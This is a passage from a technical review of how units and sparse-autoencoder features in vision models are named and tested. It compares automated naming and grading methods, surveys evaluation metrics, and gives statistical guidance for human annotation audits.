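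The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and for the two algorithms all three descriptions were equivalent only 25 per cent of the time. In 30 per cent of groups, all three were different. Johnson and colleagues could find out which descriptions were right by testing them on new photographs, and an auditor can test a hypothesis about an ordinary model in the same way.

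### Known cues in work from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests with known cues have mostly evaluated software rather than people. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tested an AI agent on 130 models built to depend on a chosen attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. The agent predicted the models' behaviour less well when the dependence was weak or contradicted common associations. Ten further models had two relevant attributes. The agent found both in four of the five models that needed the two together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. It probably stopped looking once it had found one, and a human auditor who finds a convincing shortcut could easily do the same.

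*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied how many training pictures of dogs had a coloured square in the corner, from none to all of them. As the share rose, its method pointed more clearly to the square. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searched for spurious concepts without bias labels, using standard datasets with known biases. Suppressing the concepts it found substantially improved accuracy for the groups with the lowest accuracy in two of the datasets. These results suggest that programs can locate some known cues, but they don't show whether a person would name those cues correctly.

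### From planted cues to natural shortcuts

Picking a cue from a list is easier than naming it freely. Someone who sees thin parallel prongs can choose "fork" because the other seven options fit less well. Without the list, the same person might write "comb" or "grey lines". The list also always includes the right answer, while an auditor's own ideas may not.

Planted cues are also often cleaner than natural ones. In the 2023 experiment, the planted patches produced the intended label in 92 to 98 per cent of pictures, while the object cues, which the researchers consider the most realistic, did so in only 31 to 43 per cent. A smiley face is also unrelated to bullfrogs, so people don't have to separate it from the animal the way they must separate water from a duck. Casper and colleagues accept that finding planted cues may be much easier than finding real faults.

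Natural shortcuts may be easier to identify in one respect, because people know that ducks live on water and may suspect the water before they see any images. Nobody would expect a planted fork to make a model answer "cicada". But someone who relies on such expectations will also suspect water when the model ignores it. Because these differences have opposite effects, an auditor can't use the 49 per cent figure to estimate how many of the names in an ordinary audit are right.

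Planting a cue gives the right answer for a class, but not for each unit inside the network. The researchers know that a fork raises the score for "cicada", but not which units respond to forks or whether any unit responds only to forks. If an annotator names one of those units "metal handles", the planted cue can't show whether the name is right. To check it, the researchers would need to add metal handles, but no forks, to photographs and measure the unit's activation.

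## Having a model write or grade the names

Testing a single name can take hundreds of images, and even GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, so researchers have built programs to name units and others to grade the names. Using a program instead of a person removes some problems, such as careless answers, but it doesn't improve the evidence. A program shown nine photographs of ducks on water can't tell any better than a person whether the ducks or the water excite the unit.

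### How programs produce names

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits each image in a collection, then names a unit with the word that best fits the images that activate it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used it with 20,000 common English words to name 64 units in a network trained to recognise scenes. It produced only 22 different names. Seven units were named "restaurants", and one was named "mississauga", a city in Canada. The researchers also point out that the method can return "zebra" when the right answer is "stripe".

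MILAN writes a free description instead. It comes from the 2022 paper that collected 60,000 human descriptions of units, and it searches for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

where E is the set of image regions in which the unit is active. The second term counts against descriptions such as "animals", which would be likely for almost any unit. CLIP-Dissect ranks its words by a weighted version of the same quantity. MILAN's developers validated its output by comparing it with what people wrote, so a mistake that people commonly make would count as a success.

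More recent methods show a unit's top images to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask what they have in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* adds contrasting examples to the prompt. This seems sensible, since seeing images that barely activate the unit helped the language model that Gu and colleagues tested a lot.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the idea to convolutional channels and to sparse autoencoder features from CLIP.

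All of these methods depend mainly on the photographs that activate a unit most, so they have the same weakness as human naming. CLIP-Dissect uses a whole collection of photographs, but if few of them show ducks on grass, "duck" and "pond" will fit the unit's activations about equally well.

### Describing a feature on a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried to do without photographs. They worked with sparse autoencoder features from the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave the model a plain white image and changed the encoder's representation h at every position to

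h′ = h + αw

where w is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Then they asked the model to describe what it saw. With a water feature switched on, the model should describe water although the image is blank.

To grade the names, the researchers had an image generator draw each one, and calculated the chance that a generated image would activate the feature more than a random photograph would. For Gemma 3, the chance was 0.68 for names from steering and 0.79 for names from top images with heatmaps. Combining the two, by steering the model while showing it the top images, gave 0.84. Names from steering did much better than names from random directions, so they do reflect the feature.

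Steering did help where an animal and its background appear together. The researchers examined the 300 features for which names from steering and from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For one, top images gave a name about a bird on a branch, and steering gave one about thin branches with berries. In Gemma 3, top images with heatmaps gave an animal name for 125 features that steering had named as background. When the researchers hid everything outside the active patches instead of using a heatmap, the number fell to 23. Because the researchers picked features on which the methods disagreed, these figures don't measure how common the mistake is. Anyone who captions top images could easily hide the surroundings, though.

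Steering shows what the language model outputs when a feature is switched on, which may differ from what switches the feature on in a photograph. It also needs a language model that can process the encoder's output, so an auditor couldn't apply it directly to an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50.

Many features had no good name, even with three candidates each. The researchers kept the best-scoring name for each of 7,690 active features, then applied two minimum scores, which only about 5,000 features met.

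### How programs grade names

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all grading methods compare two lists of numbers for the same images. One list holds the unit's activations, and the other records how well the name fits each image. The methods differ in where the images come from and how they compare the lists.

*CoSy* (2024) generates its images. It gives the name to an image generator as a prompt, runs the results through the network, and compares the activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. As *LINE* explains, one of its two scores is

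(mean activation on generated images − mean activation on controls) / standard deviation on controls

The other, called AUC, is the chance that a generated image excites the unit more than a control does. An auditor can test any name this way, even one with no labelled photographs. But a generator asked for a duck will probably draw it on water, and that image will also excite a unit that responds to water. Testing with generated images may also favour methods such as *LINE*, which use generated images to find names.

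A small example shows a more basic problem with both scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a wire fence, and 50 of those fences are chain-link. A unit has an activation of 1 for every photograph of a wire fence and 0 for the rest. The table compares the right name, "wire fence", with one that is too narrow, "chain-link fence".

| Measure | "Wire fence" | "Chain-link fence" |
|---|---|---|
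| Difference in mean activation | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Overlap (images that are active and fit the name, divided by images that are either) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first two measures hardly change, because the 50 fences that the narrow name misses are few compared with the 9,900 photographs without a fence. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this kind of check on 18 measures. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, and in another they added labels to make the concept too broad. Only five measures passed both tests, and neither of CoSy's scores was among them. The five were correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds).

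The choice of images can also make a good measure fail. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it from only top images and a few random ones. Suppose someone names the Monarch unit "butterfly" and tests the name on five random ImageNet photographs. The chance that at least one shows another kind of butterfly is about 2.5 per cent, so the test will almost never reveal that the name is too broad.

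Some tests use no new images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a model describes a feature from a set of images, then a separate run of the same model is given the same images and tries to pick the right description from five. This can catch a description that doesn't fit the images. But if every image shows a duck on water, "duck" will pass even if the feature responds to the water.

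### One unit, three confirmed names

Dalal and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect with two other ways of naming units. Their own method, Concept Induction, is a logical reasoning program that uses photographs with labelled objects. It searches about two million Wikipedia categories for one that covers the images that activate a unit strongly and excludes those that activate it weakly or not at all. For the other method, they gave GPT-4 the object labels from both groups and asked it what distinguished the strongly activating images.

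They then searched Google Images for each name and ran the images they found through the network. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its images activated the unit, regardless of how many other images also activated it.

| Method | Units with a confirmed name | Different names among them | Units whose name also passed a significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
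| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

The 19 in the first row is the number of different names among the 20 confirmed ones, not a success rate. About 50 units were active, so Concept Induction had a name confirmed for roughly 40 per cent of them and GPT-4 for 54 per cent. The researchers rank Concept Induction first partly because it produced more varied names. An auditor who wants a usable name for as many units as possible might prefer GPT-4.

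The criterion is weak because it ignores how often images for other names activate the unit. One unit passed as "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, because 95.5 per cent of the images for that name activated it, but 85.0 per cent of images for other names did too. Learning that this unit is active therefore multiplies the odds of a central reservation by only about 1.1.

Another unit passed under three names that can't all be right:

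| Name | Method | Images for this name that activated the unit | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Concept Induction | 92% | 70% |
| Dining | CLIP-Dissect | 93% | 74% |
| Outdoor scenery | GPT-4 | 92% | 74% |

All three names also passed the significance test, which checks only whether activations tend to be higher for the named images than for others. For "slope", the average activation was 1.59 for the named images and 1.37 for the others. A unit that responds to most pictures can pass with almost any name. An auditor who had tried only one method would have had no reason to doubt the result.

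The threshold for "activating" a unit also seems to have been low. The paper's captions give it as 80 per cent of the unit's maximum, but the median activations are consistent with a threshold of zero. For example, more than half of the non-skyscraper images "activated" one skyscraper unit, although their median activation was 0.33, compared with 4.42 for skyscrapers.

### Predicting activations from the name

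A more demanding test is to predict a feature's activation from its name alone. In 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted such a test from language models to vision. They divided each image into a four-by-four grid and had a captioning model describe every patch. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most. A language model wrote a name based on the captions and activations for five of them. It then used the name and the patch captions to predict the activation of each patch in the other five images and in five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

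One study tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, with up to 200 features each. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one of these setups lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model was using what the captions described. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the feature, the captions or the language model.

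A name can also score high while leaving out part of what activates the feature. The language model named one feature after green vegetation, and the name scored 0.76. But one of the patches described to the model showed blue sky and cloud, and it activated the feature more strongly than a patch of grass did. The test also takes half its images from the top activations and half at random, a sampling method that Oikarinen and colleagues found unreliable.

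To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers recruited 21 people and kept the answers of the 16 who gave usable descriptions. Participants named two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water, and predicted the activations of patches in 20 images. Across the 14 images on which the feature was active, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model scored higher than people on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

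This suggests that people and the model find the same images hard. But the evidence covers only two features, both easy to name, so it can't show whether people understand high-scoring features well.

### Measures that disagree

Developers of sparse autoencoders use many other measures, which are quicker to calculate because they don't require naming the features. Some measure properties of the autoencoder itself, such as how well it reconstructs activations or whether it contains near-duplicate features. The monosemanticity score measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another.

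Chiaburu and colleagues compared six of these measures with their own score across the 27 combinations. Only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what theory predicts. For instance, sparser autoencoders tended to have more near-duplicate features. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the prediction score correlated strongly with any other measure.

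The disagreement between the measures can change whether a developer concludes that an autoencoder made a model easier or harder to interpret. For DINO features on bird photographs, the monosemanticity score was slightly higher for the model's original units (0.060) than for the autoencoder's features (0.050), but the prediction score was higher for the autoencoder's features (0.35) than for the original units (0.28).

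A measure should at least score trained features higher than random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested this on CLIP against an untrained autoencoder and random activations. The only measures that passed were one called TAPAScore and the paper's own, which match features to concepts that people have labelled in the images. Another measure, CKNNA, scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones.

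Research that isn't specific to vision has found similar problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and found that it scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for random transformers and trained ones. Like the above-chance score of the untrained ResNet-50, these results show that a good score doesn't prove that training produced the feature.

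Some of the evidence is positive. In *SAEBench* (2025), which covers language models, autoencoders scored only slightly better on automatic interpretability when the underlying model was trained than when it was untrained, but clearly better on most tests that used labelled data.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found a large difference from random in DINOv2. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words into categories, and calculated

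coverage = classes that activate the feature / all ImageNet classes in the smallest category that contains them

A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of 491,520 random directions and none of 61,440 original units. This is strong evidence that the autoencoder found something real, but only in about one feature in a thousand. The measure is also unsuited to finding shortcuts. A feature that responds to water would be active for ducks, hippopotamuses and canoes, which share only a very broad category, so its coverage would be low even if "water" were the right name.

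### What programs do better

Chiaburu and colleagues' participants took 25 minutes on average for two features. At that rate, one person would need more than 1,100 hours to go through the study's roughly 5,400 features once. Zimmermann and colleagues spent at least $12,000 on people's answers about nine models. Their later similarity score needs no new answers, and its averages for whole models had a 0.98 correlation with the averages from people's answers. The score doesn't test names, but an auditor could use it to set aside units that people are unlikely to understand.

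Programs can also test a name on far more images than a person could view. The problem with the name "Monarch detector", for example, became clear only from activations on more than 700,000 photographs. People can still judge whether a name fits each image if the images are well chosen. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a crowd study that estimates how well a name fits across all images, not only those that activate the feature most. Their statistical method for combining answers cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

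Automatic tests are easy to repeat, too. Another team can run the same prompts on the same images and see whether a different name scores higher. Programs are also more accurate than people at some tasks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that computed measures often outperformed human participants at assessing how clear or mixed a unit's example images are. But if a program confuses ducks with water, repeating the test won't reveal the mistake, because the program will make it every time.

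Comparing methods that use different evidence is more informative. Ferrando and colleagues found that names from top images generally scored better when steering had produced a similar name. Steering descriptions come from a blank image, so incidental content in the photographs can't cause errors in them. An auditor could more readily accept names on which the two methods agree and have people check the rest.

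## Designing an annotation round in which a name can fail

An auditor who asks people what a unit's top photographs have in common will nearly always get a name, even when no good one exists. The name is informative only if some result could have made the auditor drop it, and whether that is possible depends mostly on the order of the steps. First, people look at varied photographs and either propose several names or answer "no clear name". The auditor then writes down one of the proposed names, tests it on new images, and only after that asks whether the named thing is core or spurious.

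No standard protocol exists for this kind of annotation round. Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI that found 128 with any human evaluation. General guidance on annotation is plentiful, however. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects it for text datasets, and most of it also applies to images.

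### Photographs and first guesses

Before anyone looks at a picture, the auditor splits the image collection into one part for naming and another for testing. From the naming part, annotators might see four photographs at each of five levels of activation: the top, the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and the middle. The lower levels matter because people's predictions got much worse on photographs that activated a unit less strongly. If annotators write "duck" for the top level and "ripples" for the others, the top level was unrepresentative. The set is also faulty if two things, such as ducks and water, appear together in every picture, so the auditor then needs to add some found or edited pictures of ducks on grass before asking for a name.

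Annotators must be allowed to answer "no clear name" and must be paid the same for that answer as for a name, because a person who has to write something will find a pattern. To check that annotators use the option, the auditor can mix in scrambled panels, each made of photographs from several unrelated units, and count how many get a name.

Annotators who see a pattern each write two names, working alone. The second name must fit the same pictures for a different reason, so someone who writes "duck" might add "water". The two names are tested against each other so that either can lose, since a name tested by itself can pass merely because the unit responds to most things. Near-synonyms such as "pond" and "lake" are useless as rivals, so annotators should also describe, for each pair, an image that fits only one of the two names.

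### Fixing the name, then testing it

The auditor now picks one name and, before opening the test images, writes down how the unit should respond if the name is correct. For example, the auditor might write, "Visible wire mesh, in front of anything, raises this unit's activation above its 95th percentile. Removing only the mesh cuts the activation by at least half." *WebXAII* (2025) summarises similar advice that studies of explanations should define what an explanation is supposed to achieve and turn that into explicit hypotheses.

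Unless a name is written down before testing, an auditor can reinterpret it to fit any result. If a tennis racket excites a unit named "wire mesh", for example, the auditor might start treating the name as "grid pattern". The new name may well be better, but the racket can't count as evidence for it, because the name was changed to fit the racket. An auditor who changes the wording after seeing results has to start again with fresh test images.

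The test needs unseen images of four kinds: mesh with an animal, mesh alone, an animal alone, and neither. The edited pairs should include a decoy, in which the editor removes another object of similar size instead of the mesh. The name fails if the decoy edit lowers the activation as much as removing the mesh does, or if a rival name predicts the activations equally well. One group should predict the unit's response without the name, like the group without reference images in the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. If this group is as accurate as people who have the name, the name does not help people predict the response.

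Someone also has to mark which photographs contain the named thing, and rare things make this harder than it sounds. In their crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13 per cent on such marks, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a lizard and two workers both say that a randomly drawn photograph does. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

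0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

Two workers who agree are therefore more likely to be wrong than right. Oikarinen and colleagues address this by showing workers more of the photographs that activate the unit and that an inexpensive image-text model rates as likely to fit the name. They then weight each answer by p(x)/q(x), the photograph's chance of selection in a random draw divided by its actual chance. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth as many photographs. They also combine the workers' answers with the image-text model's estimate for each photograph, so the model's mistakes can carry over into the result. Workers should not see the activations while they label, or they may find mesh wherever the unit is active.

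### Classifying last

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on what the class means, so people can judge this from words alone. The auditor gives a new group of people the tested name, such as "wire mesh", and the definition of the class, without the unit's images, and asks whether wire mesh is part of what "cougar" means. In the ImageNet audits, workers inferred the feature and judged it in one step, so nobody can tell whether a wrong verdict came from misreading the images or misunderstanding the question.

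A feature belongs in a third category, "unresolved", if a rival name survived the test and would reverse the verdict, as "cougar fur" would here. Forcing it into either of the other two would hide the auditor's uncertainty in the total. The instructions also need care because Klie and colleagues warn that the wording of guidelines can introduce bias. Worked examples should come from classes outside the audit.

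### How many answers one unit needs

If a proportion p of n independent answers is right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 30 answers and 80 per cent correct, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the unit's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 94 per cent. A margin of 8 points takes about 100 answers, and 5 points takes about 246, so an auditor who wants to vouch for a single unit needs more than 30. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 for their 2023 study of nine models because they could accept a standard deviation of 0.1 for each unit and were mainly comparing averages over 84 units.

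When many units are tested, some will also pass by luck. Someone who guesses on 30 two-way choices will get at least 20 right about 5 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 20, about 350 of 7,000 units that nobody understood at all would pass. Raising the pass mark to 24 would reduce that to about five.

Answers are also rarely independent. In the 2023 study, the 30 answers for a unit came from ten sets of images, each shown to three people, and one confusing set could mislead all three. If answers within a set had a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), 30 answers would give only as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 14 points to 17.

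The same people also judge many units, and each person's habits affect all of their answers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated this effect with ratings of social media comments. When they ignored who had rated what across comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to show that one model was more accurate than another, but it took 2,500 when they kept each batch of comments together with its raters. An auditor can make this correction only if every answer has an identifier for the person who gave it.

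### What a majority vote removes

Suppose each of five annotators is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Voting cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to about 6. The last column of this table assumes that each person is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but that half of those errors occur because the images for one feature in ten mislead everyone. It also assumes that errors on the other features are independent.

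| Annotators | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |
| 7 | 3% | 10% |

The last column never falls below 10 per cent, however many people vote. On some features, voting increases the error rate. If the pictures lead 60 per cent of people to the wrong answer, a majority of five will be wrong 68 per cent of the time, and a larger group will be wrong more often.

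*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports simulations of complex image annotation in which agreement scores rose steeply with the first few raters but gained little beyond six to eight. The money for more annotators is better spent on showing different annotators different photographs of the same unit. If one set happens to show only ducks on water, the people who saw another set will disagree, and the auditor will notice a problem that would have been missed if everyone had seen the first set and agreed.

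### Correcting the headline count

Annotators' mistakes don't cancel out in an audit's total, because core features far outnumber spurious ones. Let N be the number of features judged and F the number flagged as spurious. Let f be the share of core features that annotators wrongly flag and m the share of spurious features that they miss. If T features are truly spurious, then

F = f(N − T) + (1 − m)T

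and therefore

T = (F − fN) / (1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to count cases of a disease with an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. The ImageNet audits flagged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious. Nobody measured f or m for them, so the rates here are assumptions. If workers wrongly flagged 5 per cent of core features and missed 20 per cent of spurious ones, then T = (630 − 250) / 0.75, or about 507 spurious features. About 405 of the 630 flags would be right and 225 wrong, and workers would have missed another 101 spurious features.

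| Core features wrongly flagged (assumed) | Spurious features missed (assumed) | Truly spurious | False flags among the 630 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 788 | 0 |
| 2% | 20% | 679 | 86 |
| 5% | 10% | 447 | 228 |
| 5% | 20% | 507 | 225 |
| 5% | 40% | 691 | 215 |
| 10% | 20% | 186 | 481 |

The share of core features wrongly flagged matters most. Raising the assumed share from 2 to 10 per cent lowers the estimated true number from 679 to 186, while doubling the share of missed features from 20 to 40 per cent has a much smaller effect on how many flags are false. If workers do better than chance, they can't have wrongly flagged more than 12.6 per cent of core features, because they would then have produced more than 630 flags. Edwards and colleagues advise excluding such impossible combinations when trying a range of assumed rates.

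It is better to measure the rates, and the sample for this should come from the audit's own features. The auditor draws some at random, settles each with careful edits, and compares the results with the annotators' verdicts. The edits aren't perfect either, but their errors have different causes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected proportion for language models that grade answers, and the algebra is the same for people:

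[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/n_c + t² m(1 − m)/n_s] / (1 − f − m)²

Here p is F/N, t is T/N, and n_c and n_s are the numbers of core and spurious features in the checked sample. A random sample of 200 features would contain about 180 core and 20 spurious ones. If the error rates in that sample matched those assumed above, the estimate would be 507 plus or minus roughly 230. Checking 1,000 features would reduce the margin to about 120.

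A small sample can make a corrected estimate too uncertain to be useful. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3 per cent of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Their corrected figure is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mostly because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

An auditor who compares two models needs the annotators' error rates for each, because one model's features may be harder to read and the difference in counts could then come from the annotators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that using one set of error rates for an automated judge across several models requires justification.

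Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It doesn't show which 225 flags are false, so anyone who plans to act on a particular flag, for instance by masking water in the training photographs, has to test that feature first.

### Catch trials and planted controls

A catch trial has an obvious answer and shows whether someone is paying attention. In the 2023 study, each participant got five catch trials mixed in with 40 real ones and had to answer at least four of the five correctly. A person clicking at random would pass 19 per cent of the time, so Zimmermann and colleagues added other checks. They excluded people who spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position in more than 90 per cent of trials. Of the 57,310 responses that failed, they rejected 10,570 only because the same worker had taken part more than once. The auditor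 should set these rules before collecting data, to avoid the temptation to exclude participants who disagree.

Klie and colleagues prefer a paid qualification test to screening workers by past approval, citing a 2021 analysis that found no clear relation between workers' approval records and the quality of their work. They also recommend piloting the task with difficult cases, first among the organisers and then with people like the eventual annotators, because experts rely on knowledge that the instructions leave out.

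Attentive people can still misread a feature, and only controls with known answers can show how often. These can be scrambled panels, features already settled by editing, or units from a model with a planted cue, provided the auditor has checked how those units respond to the cue. Controls should look like ordinary tasks, and a good share should be spurious, so that nobody can score well by always answering "core". Planted cues tend to be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good score on them is only a minimum requirement. Klie and colleagues examined text-dataset papers with human annotation and found that 9 per cent mentioned control questions.

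### What it costs

The 2023 estimate for GoogLeNet was about $25,000 for over 200,000 responses, or about 12 cents each. This covers predictions about every unit, but not the collection of names. Names are cheap to collect by comparison. Workers in the 2022 collection received eight cents per description, so at that rate three descriptions for each of the roughly 7,000 units would cost about $1,700 before fees.

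Most of the money goes on testing. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three workers mark all 50,000 photographs in their collection for one name would cost about 600 dollars. With their sampling and pooling methods, they used 90 photographs and two workers, which cost 72 cents a name at six cents per page of 15 photographs. At the 15 dollars an hour that Zimmermann and colleagues aimed for, six cents pays for 14 seconds of work. If a page takes a minute, testing each name at that wage costs 3 dollars.

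At that rate, testing three rival names for each of the 630 flagged features would cost about 5,700 dollars, plus the work of making and checking edits. An auditor can cut this cost by first measuring how much the model's accuracy depends on the region each feature marks, which doesn't require a name, and then testing names only for features where the loss of accuracy is large. A small budget is better spent testing 50 features properly than labeling 5,000 from their top images.

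### What to publish

Reviews keep finding that studies leave out the details needed to judge them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard reporting guidelines for user studies, and Klie and colleagues recommend releasing the raw annotations along with the final labels. For an audit of named features, another team would need:

- the model's weights, the exact unit or autoencoder feature, and the rule for computing its activation
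- every image that annotators saw, with its activation, and the separate set used for testing
- the instructions, word for word, including the worked examples
- each answer with an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it, and the excluded answers with the reason for exclusion
- the name as fixed before the test, with its date and predictions, and the rivals that lost
- the units that got "no clear name", without which readers can't tell how selective the list is
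- edited images beside their originals, including the decoys
- results on the controls, the raw and corrected counts, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover.

The dataset from the 2023 study already includes some of the items on this list, namely the query and reference images and both the accepted and rejected responses. If it also included the activations and edits, a reader who suspects that "pond" should have been "ripples" could test "ripples" on the same images without recruiting anyone.
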